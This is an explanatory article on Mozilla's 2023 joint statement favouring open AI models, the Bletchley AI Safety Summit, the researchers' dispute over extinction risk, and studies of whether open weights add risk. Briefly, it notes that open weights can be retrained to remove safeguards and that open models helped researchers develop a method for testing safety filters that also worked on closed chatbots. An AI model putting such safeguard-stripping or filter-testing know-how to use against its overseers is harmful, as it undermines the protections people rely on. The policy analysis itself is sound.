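# The 2023 Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness and the Dispute over Expert Consensus at the Bletchley Summit

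## The Bletchley summit and the dispute among AI researchers in 2023

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, north of London. It was the first international summit on the dangers of the most capable AI systems. In the same week Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which argued that openness makes AI safer. Two of its signatories, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, were among the best-known machine-learning scientists in the world and were also arguing publicly that fears of human extinction from AI were overblown. Scientists of equal standing held the opposite view. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had cited warnings like theirs when he called the summit, so the experts were publicly divided over his reasons for holding it.

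### What the summit was for

Sunak announced the meeting on 7 June 2023. His government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the "dozens of leading experts" who had warned a week earlier that AI might endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. The government announced the place and month on 24 August in *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023).

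Officials built the agenda around frontier AI, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They gave two reasons for this focus. Even the people who build such models struggle to predict what the next ones will be able to do, and by default a wide range of people, some of them hostile, could get hold of the models. Within frontier AI, officials picked out two risks, loss of control and misuse, such as an attacker using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack. They left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to national governments and existing international processes. They said they wanted to avoid duplicating that work and denied that they were playing those harms down, but much of the criticism that autumn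 was about this choice.

The UK government planned for around 100 participants. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150 representatives. The government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 27 governments besides the British one, including China and the United States, along with 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry bodies, and seven multilateral organisations. Half of the companies and industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list also includes advocates of open models such as Meta, the French start-up Mistral, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the Mozilla Foundation, so the joint statement was not a protest by people whom the organisers had shut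 out.

### Open models, closed models and the risks in dispute

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further, including to remove its safeguards.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 as an open-weight model, which meant that people who accepted Meta's licence could download, run and modify the weights. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March as a closed model. It kept the weights, and everyone else used the model through ChatGPT or a paid programming interface. After release, OpenAI could still watch for abuse, change GPT-4's safeguards or cut off a customer, while Meta could do none of this to a copy of Llama 2 running on somebody else's computer, and could not recall the copy.

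"Open source AI" is a stricter term, meaning AI that others may use, study, change and share. People disagree about how much a developer must publish for a model to qualify. They disputed whether Llama 2 did, because Meta withheld the training data and its licence prohibited some uses. In 2023 many writers used the two terms interchangeably. For example, Mark Surman and a co-author described models with widely accessible weights as "in essence, open-source foundation models" in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023).

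Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Many people used "existential risk" to mean the same thing, but that term also covers outcomes that people survive but that permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It could lead to extinction, but a person can think loss of control is quite possible and still expect the consequences to be much less severe than extinction.

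Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape regulation to serve their own interests, for example by keeping competitors out. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) records the concern that complex rules and compliance costs could favour technology giants over start-ups. A firm with a closed model might also gain from rules that make open release difficult, and LeCun and Ng suspected that talk of extinction was helping to bring about such rules.

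### The four scientists

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the Mila research institute in Montreal, shared his alarm. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, so he had a professional stake in open release. Ng co-founded Google's deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and by 2023 was at AI Fund, which builds and funds start-ups.

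Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies almost all current AI. This is why journalists call them "godfathers" of AI, and why their disagreement drew so much attention. Outsiders could not settle it by comparing credentials. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported around the time of the summit that all four were arguing over extinction risk in articles and social media posts.

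### Four statements before the summit

By then researchers had been signing public statements about AI for much of the year. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The organisers said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not asking for a halt to all AI research or to systems already on the market. Aguirre reported a year later, in *The Pause Letter* (2024), that more than 30,000 people had signed. Bengio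 was one of them, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made no policy demand and did not estimate how likely extinction was. It was meant to make it easier for people to voice such concerns, according to its preamble, as described in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center listed Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic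 among them, and noted that no leader from Meta had signed. Sunak had met the heads of those three companies in Downing Street that month, and his government cited the Center's warning on 7 June.

On the day of Sunak's announcement, BCS, the UK's chartered institute for computing, began inviting signatures for a reply to counter what it called "AI doom". The letter begins by stating that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity", then says a good outcome depends on getting critical decisions about AI right. The signatories asked Britain to lead on professional and technical standards, supported by a code of conduct and properly funded regulation. BCS (2023) counted 1,374 signatures on 14 July, and Fortune (2023) reported the letter's publication on 18 July. The signatories came from universities, industry, health care and professional bodies, so the list is better evidence of opinion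 across British computing and its users than among people who build large models.

The October document, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), was a policy paper with 24 authors, whereas the others had signatories. Its authors included the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Dawn Song and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The paper described large-scale social harms, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. Time reported that it called for national and international standards and for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. VentureBeat noted that it came out a week before the summit. A later version appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*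 (2024).

These numbers should not be compared as if they were votes. The pause letter took signatures from the public, while the Center for AI Safety verified its signatories by email or personal contact. The propositions also differ. A person could sign the pause letter out of worry about propaganda and lost jobs, both of which it covers, without thinking about extinction.

### The civil society letter

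On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data and AI, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. The signatories included Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO. As Cantwell-Corn (2023) set out in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, they objected that the government had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also objected that it had put speculative dangers ahead of existing harms, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and discredited predictive policing.

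Stephanie Hare made a similar point in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views from the London defence think tank RUSI, where she called civil society "noticeably absent" from the guest list. This was a slight overstatement, since the Mozilla Foundation and the AI Now Institute, which both signed the letter, appear on the final list of attendees. However, the list includes no trade unions.

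The civil society letter and the joint statement called for different remedies, although Mozilla signed both and both sets of signatories worried about a few firms gathering too much power. The government could have met the letter's demands in full by inviting unions and adding a day on workplace surveillance, even if every frontier model stayed closed. It could also have promised never to restrict open-weight models without inviting the unions. The letter made a claim about priorities, so its signatories did not have to take a view on whether AI could cause extinction. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* identified Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, as one of them.

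### What would count as expert consensus

Expert consensus is broad agreement on a stated proposition among people with relevant expertise. Judging a claim of consensus requires knowing who counts as an expert, which proposition they agree on, and how their agreement was measured.

Deciding who counts as an expert on AI risk is harder than it looks. Hinton and LeCun know as much as anyone about training neural networks, but the case for or against extinction risk also depends on how institutions behave and how hard it is to make a biological weapon, and a Turing Award is not evidence of expertise in those subjects. The Center for AI Safety included philosophers, pandemic scientists and nuclear scientists in its coalition for roughly this reason. The Trades Union Congress could fairly add that its own officials know more than most computer scientists about how AI affects people at work.

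Whether experts agree also depends on which of four separate claims is being considered: "AI carries serious risks", "reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority", "extinction is likely" or "publishing a model's weights makes catastrophe more likely". Agreement on the mildest does not support the others, and a researcher could accept the first two while rejecting the rest.

A list of signatures is a weak measure of consensus because it shows who agreed but not how many people saw the text and declined to sign. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), a research centre at Berkeley, called the October paper a "consensus paper", but the consensus was only among its 24 authors. A survey of a defined group of researchers is a better measure if enough of them answer and the wording is clear. Agreement among governments on a text is a diplomatic consensus, which ministers can reach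 while scientists still disagree. British officials cautioned that their summary of the pre-summit meetings did not represent a majority or consensus view, because the meetings had not tested for one.

### Timeline, 24 October to 7 November 2023

- 24 October: Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors release their policy paper.
- 25 October: The British government publishes a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. (This is the date in the chair's summary; the Institute for Government (2023) put publication alongside Sunak's speech a day later.)
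- 26 October: Sunak argues in a speech that countries must address the risks of AI if they want its benefits.
- 27 October: The government publishes a paper on safety processes for AI developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI publish their own safety policies.
- 30 October: The civil society groups release their letter. In Washington, President Biden issues an executive order on AI.
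- 31 October: The government updates its list of attendees. The organisers of the civil society letter speak at the AI and Society Forum in London.
- During the same week: Mozilla publishes the joint statement.
- 1 November: The summit opens. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration, as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported, and the government publishes the day's discussions in *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023).
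- 2 November: Countries back a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI under Bengio's leadership. A number of governments and companies agree on state-led testing of the next generation of models before release.
- 7 November: Surman and his co-author look back on the summit for Mozilla and report that more than 1,500 other people have signed the joint statement.

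## The text and signatories of the joint statement

The joint statement is fewer than 400 words long. It has no references or data, and it mentions no company, law or government. People inferred much of its meaning from who signed it and the week it was published.

### Release, authorship and purpose

Reports date the statement to 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened. The Mozilla page that hosts the text is undated. Surman and his co-author wrote on 7 November that they had signed it "last week", which fits 31 October or any other day that week.

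The text names no drafter either. Its first two signatories are Camille François of Columbia University and Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation. Their place at the top of the list suggests that they led the effort, but it does not show who wrote the statement.

*A Third Way on AI*, an essay for Mozilla by Surman and his co-author, explains the purpose of the statement. They objected that much of the talk around the summit had presented AI as a choice between "unbridled optimism, or existential fear", and they wanted room for people who held neither view. They also wanted the statement to record their view that open source and open science were useful tools rather than a threat, though they would not solve every problem. They wanted governments to take their time over rules for open models, and cited President Biden's executive order as a good example. It told the US Department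 of Commerce to collect views on the risks and benefits of models with widely accessible weights.

They were less happy with the summit, which they thought relied too much on companies regulating themselves. They disliked suggestions there that governments might license large language models. They also wrote that some people were using fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open source AI. None of these complaints is in the statement itself.

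François later worked on what "open" should mean. In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people from companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society to discuss the question, according to Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024). The paper that followed, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* by Basdevant, François and colleagues, sets out how each component of an AI model contributes to its openness, without prescribing how open a model should be. LeCun and Surman both contributed.

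### What the signatories wrote

In the opening paragraph, the signatories call for "openness, transparency, and broad access" to reduce current and future harms from AI, and say this should be a global priority. Five months earlier, the Center for AI Safety had used the phrase "global priority" about the risk of extinction from AI. Whether or not they repeated the phrase deliberately, the signatories were asking for openness to get the same priority that the Center had sought for extinction risk.

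The second paragraph contains most of the argument. The signatories acknowledged that openly available models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. But they argued that proprietary technologies carry the same risks and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. They rejected the idea that "tight and proprietary control" of foundational models is the only way to protect society from large-scale harm, calling it naive at best and dangerous at worst.

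The word "only" limits what the statement rejects. Few people in 2023 argued that keeping models closed was sufficient for safety or that no other measure would help, and the signatories did not name anyone who did. A more common view was that developers should not release the weights of the most capable models until somebody had checked what the models could do. Someone with that view could still agree with the sentence as written.

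In the third paragraph, the signatories warned that rushing towards the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power in ways that hurt competition and innovation. They added that open models can inform public debate and improve policy. They did not object to regulation as such, but they did not describe the wrong kind, so a signatory could have had in mind a licensing scheme, a ban on releasing weights or a badly drafted law.

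The fourth paragraph acknowledges that people disagree about what "open" means for AI, and says the disagreement should encourage experiment rather than hold it up. The fifth calls for investment in "a spectrum of approaches", from open source to open science, with three aims:

1. To speed up understanding of what AI can do and what harm it can cause, by enabling independent research, collaboration and the sharing of knowledge.
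2. To increase public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems.
3. To lower the barriers to entry for new players who focus on responsible AI.

These aims need different amounts of openness. Independent researchers can do some of their work through a programming interface, but they need the weights to study a model's internal workings or test the effects of retraining it. Regulators could monitor large systems through confidential inspections without any model becoming public. Start-ups gain from free weights, but the third aim is mainly about competition, and it contributes to safety only if the newcomers are responsible. Free weights also lower the barriers for careless developers. Mozilla's *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, a paper on its own programme, repeats the wording of this third aim almost exactly.

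The statement closes by describing the signatories as a diverse group with different views on how developers should manage and release open source AI. They agreed that open, responsible and transparent approaches will be critical to safety. The last line calls openness "an antidote, not a poison".

### The argument as premises and conclusion

The signatories did not set their case out formally. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs roughly as follows.

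1. AI systems cause harm now and may cause more in future, and people should reduce that harm. (Stated. Partly empirical and partly a value judgement.)
2. People can misuse open models, and they can misuse closed ones too. (Stated. Empirical.)
3. In the past, wider access and public scrutiny have made technologies safer. (Stated. Empirical.)
4. AI models resemble those earlier technologies closely enough for the same thing to happen again. (Assumed. Empirical.)
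5. Hasty regulation of the wrong kind can concentrate power in a few firms. (Stated. Empirical.)
6. Concentrated power makes AI less safe, or at least less accountable. (Assumed. Partly empirical and partly a value judgement.)
7. Openness is therefore essential to making AI safe, and society should invest in it. (Conclusion.)

Premise 2 is true but supports the argument less than it appears to, because two things can both be open to abuse while one is abused far more. The useful quantity for a decision about releasing a model is the marginal risk, the extra risk that open release adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible. The statement contains no estimate of this. Mozilla recorded that participants at the 2024 meeting thought comparing marginal risks was a promising way to make the debate more rigorous.

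Premises 3 and 4 are central to the case. The statement supports them with a general appeal to history, but Mozilla's staff were more specific elsewhere. Mozilla pointed out that open source software had made bugs easier to find and fix, and that limits on openness, such as export controls on encryption in early web browsers, had proved counterproductive. In *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to US senators dated 8 November, Surman (2023) gave an example from AI. Researchers had used open models to develop a method for testing the safety filters of language models, and it also worked on popular closed chatbots. This shows that open models can help outsiders both find faults in closed models and work out how to attack them. Surman himself wrote that the research had revealed a potential vector of attack.

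The comparison with software is weak on the question of fixing faults. A programmer who finds a bug in open source code can usually read the faulty line, correct it and publish the fix, but nobody can read a language model's weights in this way. A person who has downloaded a model to misuse it also has no reason to install a safer version. Openness may still do more good than harm, but the record of open source software is not enough to show that.

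The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. If scrutiny has made other technologies safer, openness can probably help with AI, but that doesn't show it is "essential". Similarly, closed control might be the best path for a small number of very dangerous models even if it isn't the only path to safety.

The statement is also ambiguous about what openness covers. On a modest reading, the signatories claimed that safety needs outside researchers, published findings and informed regulators. A company could meet these conditions without releasing its model weights. On a stronger reading, they claimed that releasing the weights of powerful models makes the world safer on balance. The phrases "broad access" and "openly available models" support the stronger reading, while the spectrum "from open source to open science" supports the modest one. Bengio or Hinton could have accepted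 much of the modest version, so the two camps disagreed more about releasing weights than about openness in general.

### What the text leaves out

The words "extinction", "existential" and "loss of control" do not appear in the statement. The nearest phrase is "society-scale harm", which could cover anything from mass disinformation to catastrophe. The signatories did not mention the summit, the British government or frontier AI.

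The signatories proposed no rule for releasing models. They did not set a capability level above which developers should withhold a model, specify tests to run before release, or say who should decide. They also did not discuss what to do if a released model later proves dangerous, which is the hardest case for their position because nobody can recall the copies.

The diversity of the signatories helps explain these omissions. In May 2024, Mozilla reported that some supporters of openness favour staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model. Others care more about openness in parts of an AI system besides the model, and others want every part to be as open as possible. The first group would accept some restrictions that the last would reject, so a more specific statement would probably have had fewer signatories.

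Surman addressed several of the missing points in his submission to the senators. He wrote that regulation is needed and that open source developers should not be exempt from it. He described openness as a spectrum and thought open and closed models could coexist. He also argued that requiring every project to meet minimum criteria for responsible release is different from banning open source because of hypothetical harms. This position is more cautious than the line about antidotes and poisons might suggest.

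Some of what he wrote would have been awkward for other signatories. He warned that some organisations use the language of openness to hide their own interests, and he said a large technology company that releases models as part of its business strategy should not expect the same treatment under liability law as a small non-profit. He did not name Meta, but the description fits it, and two of Meta's most senior AI researchers had signed the statement with him. He also urged scepticism towards the idea, close to one Ng has argued for, that governments should regulate only the applications of AI and not the underlying models.

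### Why signing was not a denial of extinction risk

The statement's claims do not depend on how likely extinction is. LeCun could sign it because he thought the danger remote and feared that alarm about it would lead to restrictions on open models. A researcher who thought the danger serious could also sign it because she wanted as many independent people as possible examining powerful systems before it was too late. Her position would be consistent even if she was wrong that openness would help.

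At least two people signed both the joint statement and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*: Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, and the security expert Bruce Schneier. Both are among the 82 people Mozilla displays as signatories. LeCun did not sign the Center's statement, as DW reported at the time.

Schneier's case shows why a signature may not reflect what the signer believes. Two days after the Center released its statement, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as placing AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered serious risks but no reason to panic, and had paid too little attention to the word "extinction". He ended by saying that he should learn not to sign group statements, but he signed Mozilla's five months later.

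His two signatures therefore make him look like someone who feared extinction and favoured openness, but by his own account he did not fear extinction. That description fits Tang better, although Tang's signatures do not show how likely Tang thought extinction was. Signing a sentence about extinction is uncertain evidence of what a person believes about it, and signing a text that never mentions extinction is much weaker evidence.

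Many readers nevertheless took the statement, with some reason, as a reply to the summit and the warnings behind it. Mozilla published it that week, LeCun and Ng were attacking the warnings elsewhere, and Surman criticised the summit a few days later. The news site DistilINFO described the letter as inspired by the summit. Its rival Baseline covered the letter together with LeCun's accusation that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were seeking regulatory capture, although the letter itself accuses no one. Mozilla's leaders kept to this account. In February 2025 Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chairwoman and another signatory, wrote in Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* that open source AI "was framed as a risk" at Bletchley.

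The statement's timing and its list of signatories are evidence of what the organisers intended, but poor evidence of what the other signatories believed.

### From about 70 names to 1,821

Baseline reported that LeCun had joined "over 70 other signatories", and DistilINFO also put the number at about 70. Surman and his co-author wrote for Mozilla that more than 1,500 others had signed by 7 November. In May 2024 Mozilla reported more than 1,800 signatories. The page that hosts the statement now shows 82 names and links to the full list of 1,821.

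More than four-fifths of the signatures arrived in the first week or so, while the summit was in the news. The total grew by about 300 over the next six months and hardly at all after that.

The additional names probably include many people without expertise. In *Openness needed for AI Safety, the battle for the future of AI*, a thread on a forum about personality types, ygolo reported having signed the letter and pointed out that its signatories include activists and that "anyone can be an activist". The post is anonymous and a weak source. But a rise from about 70 to 1,500 signatures in a week is what one would expect of a letter open to the public, and Mozilla is unlikely to have invited that many specialists individually in that time. The figure of 1,821 measures public support among people who heard about the letter, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a count of experts.

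### Who the 82 displayed signatories were

Mozilla lists an affiliation for all but three of the 82 displayed names, which makes them easier to analyse. The table below places each person in one group under the following rules, applied in order.

1. A person counts as a machine-learning researcher if technical research on building, training or testing machine-learning models, or on the data behind them, has been a main part of their career. Their employer makes no difference.
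2. Of the rest, anyone whose entry gives a present or former public office counts as an official.
3. Everyone else goes by the listed affiliation. Universities and public research institutes count as academic. Non-profits, think tanks, news outlets and open source projects count as civil society, and so do all parts of Mozilla. Other businesses and investment funds count as companies.

| Group | Number | Signatories |
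|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 19 | Biderman, Birhane, Buolamwini, Debbah, Gokaslan, Jernite, Jitsev, Lane, LeCun, Longpre, Mensch, Ng, Pineau, Raji, Richards, Rish, Soldaini, Storchan, van de Panne |
| Other academics | 11 | Bouverot, Douzet, François, Hendrickson, Lakhani, Narayanan, Nelson, Schaake, Schneier, Sportisse, von Hippel |
| Civil society | 27 | Alotta, Baker, Bdeir, Behlendorf, Draief, Givens, Granger, Jones, Kak, Keller, Khalifah, Krikorian, Maffulli, McSherry, Morar, Nanabhay, Renda, Ressa, Sharma, Skowron, Solomon, Stepanian, Stihler, Surman, Syed, Udom, Wales |
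| Companies | 20 | Ahmadi, Alsafar, Beaudoin, Beutel, Borthwick, Bracken, Chaumond, Gade, Gorintin, Krishnamurthy, Lyseggen, Marby, McGregor, Midha, Moiloa, O, O'Reilly, Peck, Soni, Topal |
| Officials, present and former | 4 | Barrot, Reda, Tang, Wong |
| Not classified | 1 | Nguyen |

Three signatories have no listed affiliation. Moez Draief co-wrote *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers* with Mozilla's president (Surman and Draief, 2023), so he is classified under Mozilla. Victor Storchan was leading machine-learning research at Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, by the time of the 2024 meeting. Huu Nguyen remains unclassified.

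Another person applying these rules would get slightly different numbers, mostly in the first row. That row includes Abeba Birhane, Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji because they test AI systems and datasets for bias and other faults. A stricter rule that covered only people who build and train models would exclude them and reduce the group to 16. A looser rule might add Draief, Nguyen, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Daniel Beutel of Flower Labs, for a total of 23. Machine-learning researchers make up between about a fifth and just over a quarter of the list, depending on the rule.

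How Mozilla is classified matters more for the other rows. Surman described it to the senators as both a non-profit foundation and a technology company. If its eight signatories were counted under companies instead of civil society, companies would become the largest group, with 28 names to civil society's 19. The official row understates the signatories' government experience because the rule classifies people by what they chose to list. Cédric O had been France's digital minister before he joined Mistral, and Alondra Nelson had led the White House science office. Jean-Noël Barrot, by contrast, was France's serving digital minister, and his government signed the Bletchley Declaration in the same week.

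The signatories included people who usually disagree with each other, as Surman and his co-author noted in Mozilla's essay. Birhane, Buolamwini, Raji and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute were known for criticising the harm that AI companies were already doing. They signed alongside Meta's chief AI scientist and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Irina Rish and Blake Richards listed Mila, Bengio's own institute, as an affiliation.

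### How many had a stake in open models

Seventeen of the 82 displayed signatories (21 per cent) listed an affiliation with one of five organisations that release open models or campaign for them: eight with Mozilla, three with Mistral, and two each with Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

The figure is a minimum. Draief and Storchan had ties to Mozilla that the list does not show. Raji, who signed as a Berkeley researcher, was also a Mozilla fellow by May 2024, according to Mozilla. Others belonged to similar organisations outside the five. Two signatories listed LAION, which publishes open datasets for training AI, and one listed the Allen Institute for AI, which develops open language models. Merouane Debbah advised the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which had released the open-weight Falcon models. The heads or senior staff of the Linux Foundation, the Open Source Initiative,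 Creative Commons and Open Future, which all promote openness as part of their purpose, also signed. Including all of these people raises the number to 28, or about a third.

The proportion is higher among the machine-learning researchers on the list. Eleven of the 19 worked for, advised or held a fellowship at one of these organisations. Ng is one of the eight with no such connection, although he was building and funding start-ups that could benefit from free models.

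A stake of this kind does not make a person's argument wrong, and some of these people presumably joined open organisations because they already thought openness was valuable. The same applies to the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed the extinction statement while running companies that sold closed models. But the 19 researchers' signatures should not be treated as 19 independent judgements. Colleagues at Meta or Mozilla share information and incentives, and some may have signed because a colleague asked them to.

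### What the list is evidence of

The signatures of LeCun, Pineau, Ng and Rish show that leading AI researchers did not all consider tight control of models the only safe course in November 2023. Support for openness also went well beyond Meta and computer science. The signatories included human rights organisations, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate in the Philippines, an African AI start-up and government ministers in Paris and Taipei.

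The list of signatories cannot show what share of researchers agreed with the statement. If the field had 10,000 members, nineteen signatures would be about 0.2 per cent of them, which is equally compatible with 5 per cent or 95 per cent of the field agreeing. The total of 1,821 signatories does not help, because nobody knows how many of them do research on AI. The displayed names are also likely to be better known than the rest, so their proportions cannot be scaled up to the whole list.

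The list of signatories is even less useful as evidence in the dispute over extinction. It shows that some eminent researchers opposed relying on closed control, which is a view about policy. LeCun and Ng did think fears of extinction were overblown, but the evidence for this comes from what they wrote and said individually.

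## Evidence on whether open models make AI safer

The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness argued that public access and scrutiny had made earlier technologies safer and would do the same for AI, but it offered no evidence about AI itself. Researchers have since studied parts of the claim: how much risk open models add, how capable they are compared with closed models, and what outsiders have done with the released weights. Even combined, these studies do not measure whether open release has made people safer overall.

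### The comparison with open source software

Outside scrutiny of software makes people safer only if somebody reads the published code and finds a flaw, somebody writes a correction, the maintainers put it in a new version, and users install that version.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) judged that publishing the code of ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers. But they expected this approach to work much less well for highly capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models such as GPT-4 that people can adapt to many tasks.

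Flaws are harder to find and fix in a model than in ordinary software, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. Testers mostly look for flaws by giving the model inputs and studying the outputs, which they can also do with a closed model. Developers usually have to train the model further to correct a flaw, and they cannot be sure that the flaw is gone or that nothing else has changed.

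Delivering the fix is harder still, because the developer cannot recall or change copies people have already downloaded. Seger and colleagues pointed out that developers cannot make sure users install a corrected version. The developer can ask hosting sites to stop distributing the model, but Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues noted in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people can still pass copies to each other directly.

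Software fixes also take time to reach users, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. AI is making this problem worse. According to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the AI research group Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Mozilla's own Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

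Past cases of outside scrutiny also support open weights less than they seem to. Kapoor and colleagues cited several in which outsiders found harm that developers had missed, including research by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who both signed the joint statement. But Buolamwini and Raji tested commercial face-analysis products without access to the models' weights. Their work is good evidence for independent testing, which companies can allow while keeping a model closed.

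### Two early analyses and the burden of proof

Seger and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that did not exist yet. They conceded that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to contribute to the most extreme harm, such as new biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. They expected the risks of open release to outweigh the benefits for some later models, and recommended keeping those closed, at least at first.

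They wanted developers to assess a highly capable model before releasing it, including what people could turn it into by training it further. They also thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness with less risk, for example by releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors supervised access. If the stakes were high enough, governments would have to enforce such measures through liability law, licensing or fines.

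Kapoor and colleagues concentrated on existing models. They examined seven studies of misuse, on subjects ranging from fraudulent emails to biological weapons, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They argued that these six studies did not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong. Nine of the paper's 25 authors, including Joelle Pineau of Meta, are among the 82 signatories Mozilla displays. Another author, Dawn Song, had written the October 2023 policy paper with Bengio and Hinton.

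Both papers could be right, since later models could do serious harm even if the evidence of harm from the models of 2023 is weak. The practical disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof before a release. If developers may release models until somebody demonstrates added harm, people will already have downloaded copies by then. Requiring developers to prove a model harmless first would probably prevent any release, because nobody can rule out every misuse of a general-purpose model.

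Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not be used to make this decision. It covers only known kinds of harm and provides no way to weigh the added risk of a release against its benefits.

### Marginal risk step by step

Kapoor and colleagues worked through the method's six steps for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for security holes.

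1. **Identify the threat.** Attackers use a model to find holes they can break in through. They may be lone hackers, small groups or states, with very different resources.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had tools for this. "Fuzzing" programs, which feed another program unusual inputs until it fails, are decades old, and anyone can download Metasploit, a free tool for testing security. Attackers also have a built-in advantage, since they need only one hole while defenders have to close them all.
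3. **Describe the defences without open models.** Organisations protect their systems in layers, so that one hole does not expose everything. They can run the same search tools first, and many pay outsiders to report holes.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model. Closed models are easier to monitor, but that may not help much, because security staff search for holes too and a developer may struggle to tell them from attackers.
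5. **Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.** Defenders can use language models as well. Researchers had already used one to extend the reach of a popular fuzzing tool, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do.
6. **State the assumptions.** The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

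They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. The comparison in the fourth step distinguishes their method from a simple test of a model. A model that correctly explains how an attack works might still add almost nothing to the risk if the attacker could have found the same explanation through a web search.

The evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. The Firefox result shows that an open model can now do skilled offensive work cheaply. It also casts doubt on the assumption that defenders can get a fix to every user before an attacker turns it into an exploit. But a laboratory result does not show how many attacks occur in practice, or how much better an attacker would do with GLM-5.3 than with a closed model. Most evaluations still fail to compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*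 (2026).

### How far open models trail closed ones

Releasing an open model adds less risk if closed models can already do everything it can than if it is the most capable model in the world. Several groups have therefore tried to measure how many months open models are behind closed ones. Epoch AI compares general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, measures hacking skill. Lyptus Research also estimated the gap in hacking skill, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

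| Measured by | Capability | Period or model | Average or estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
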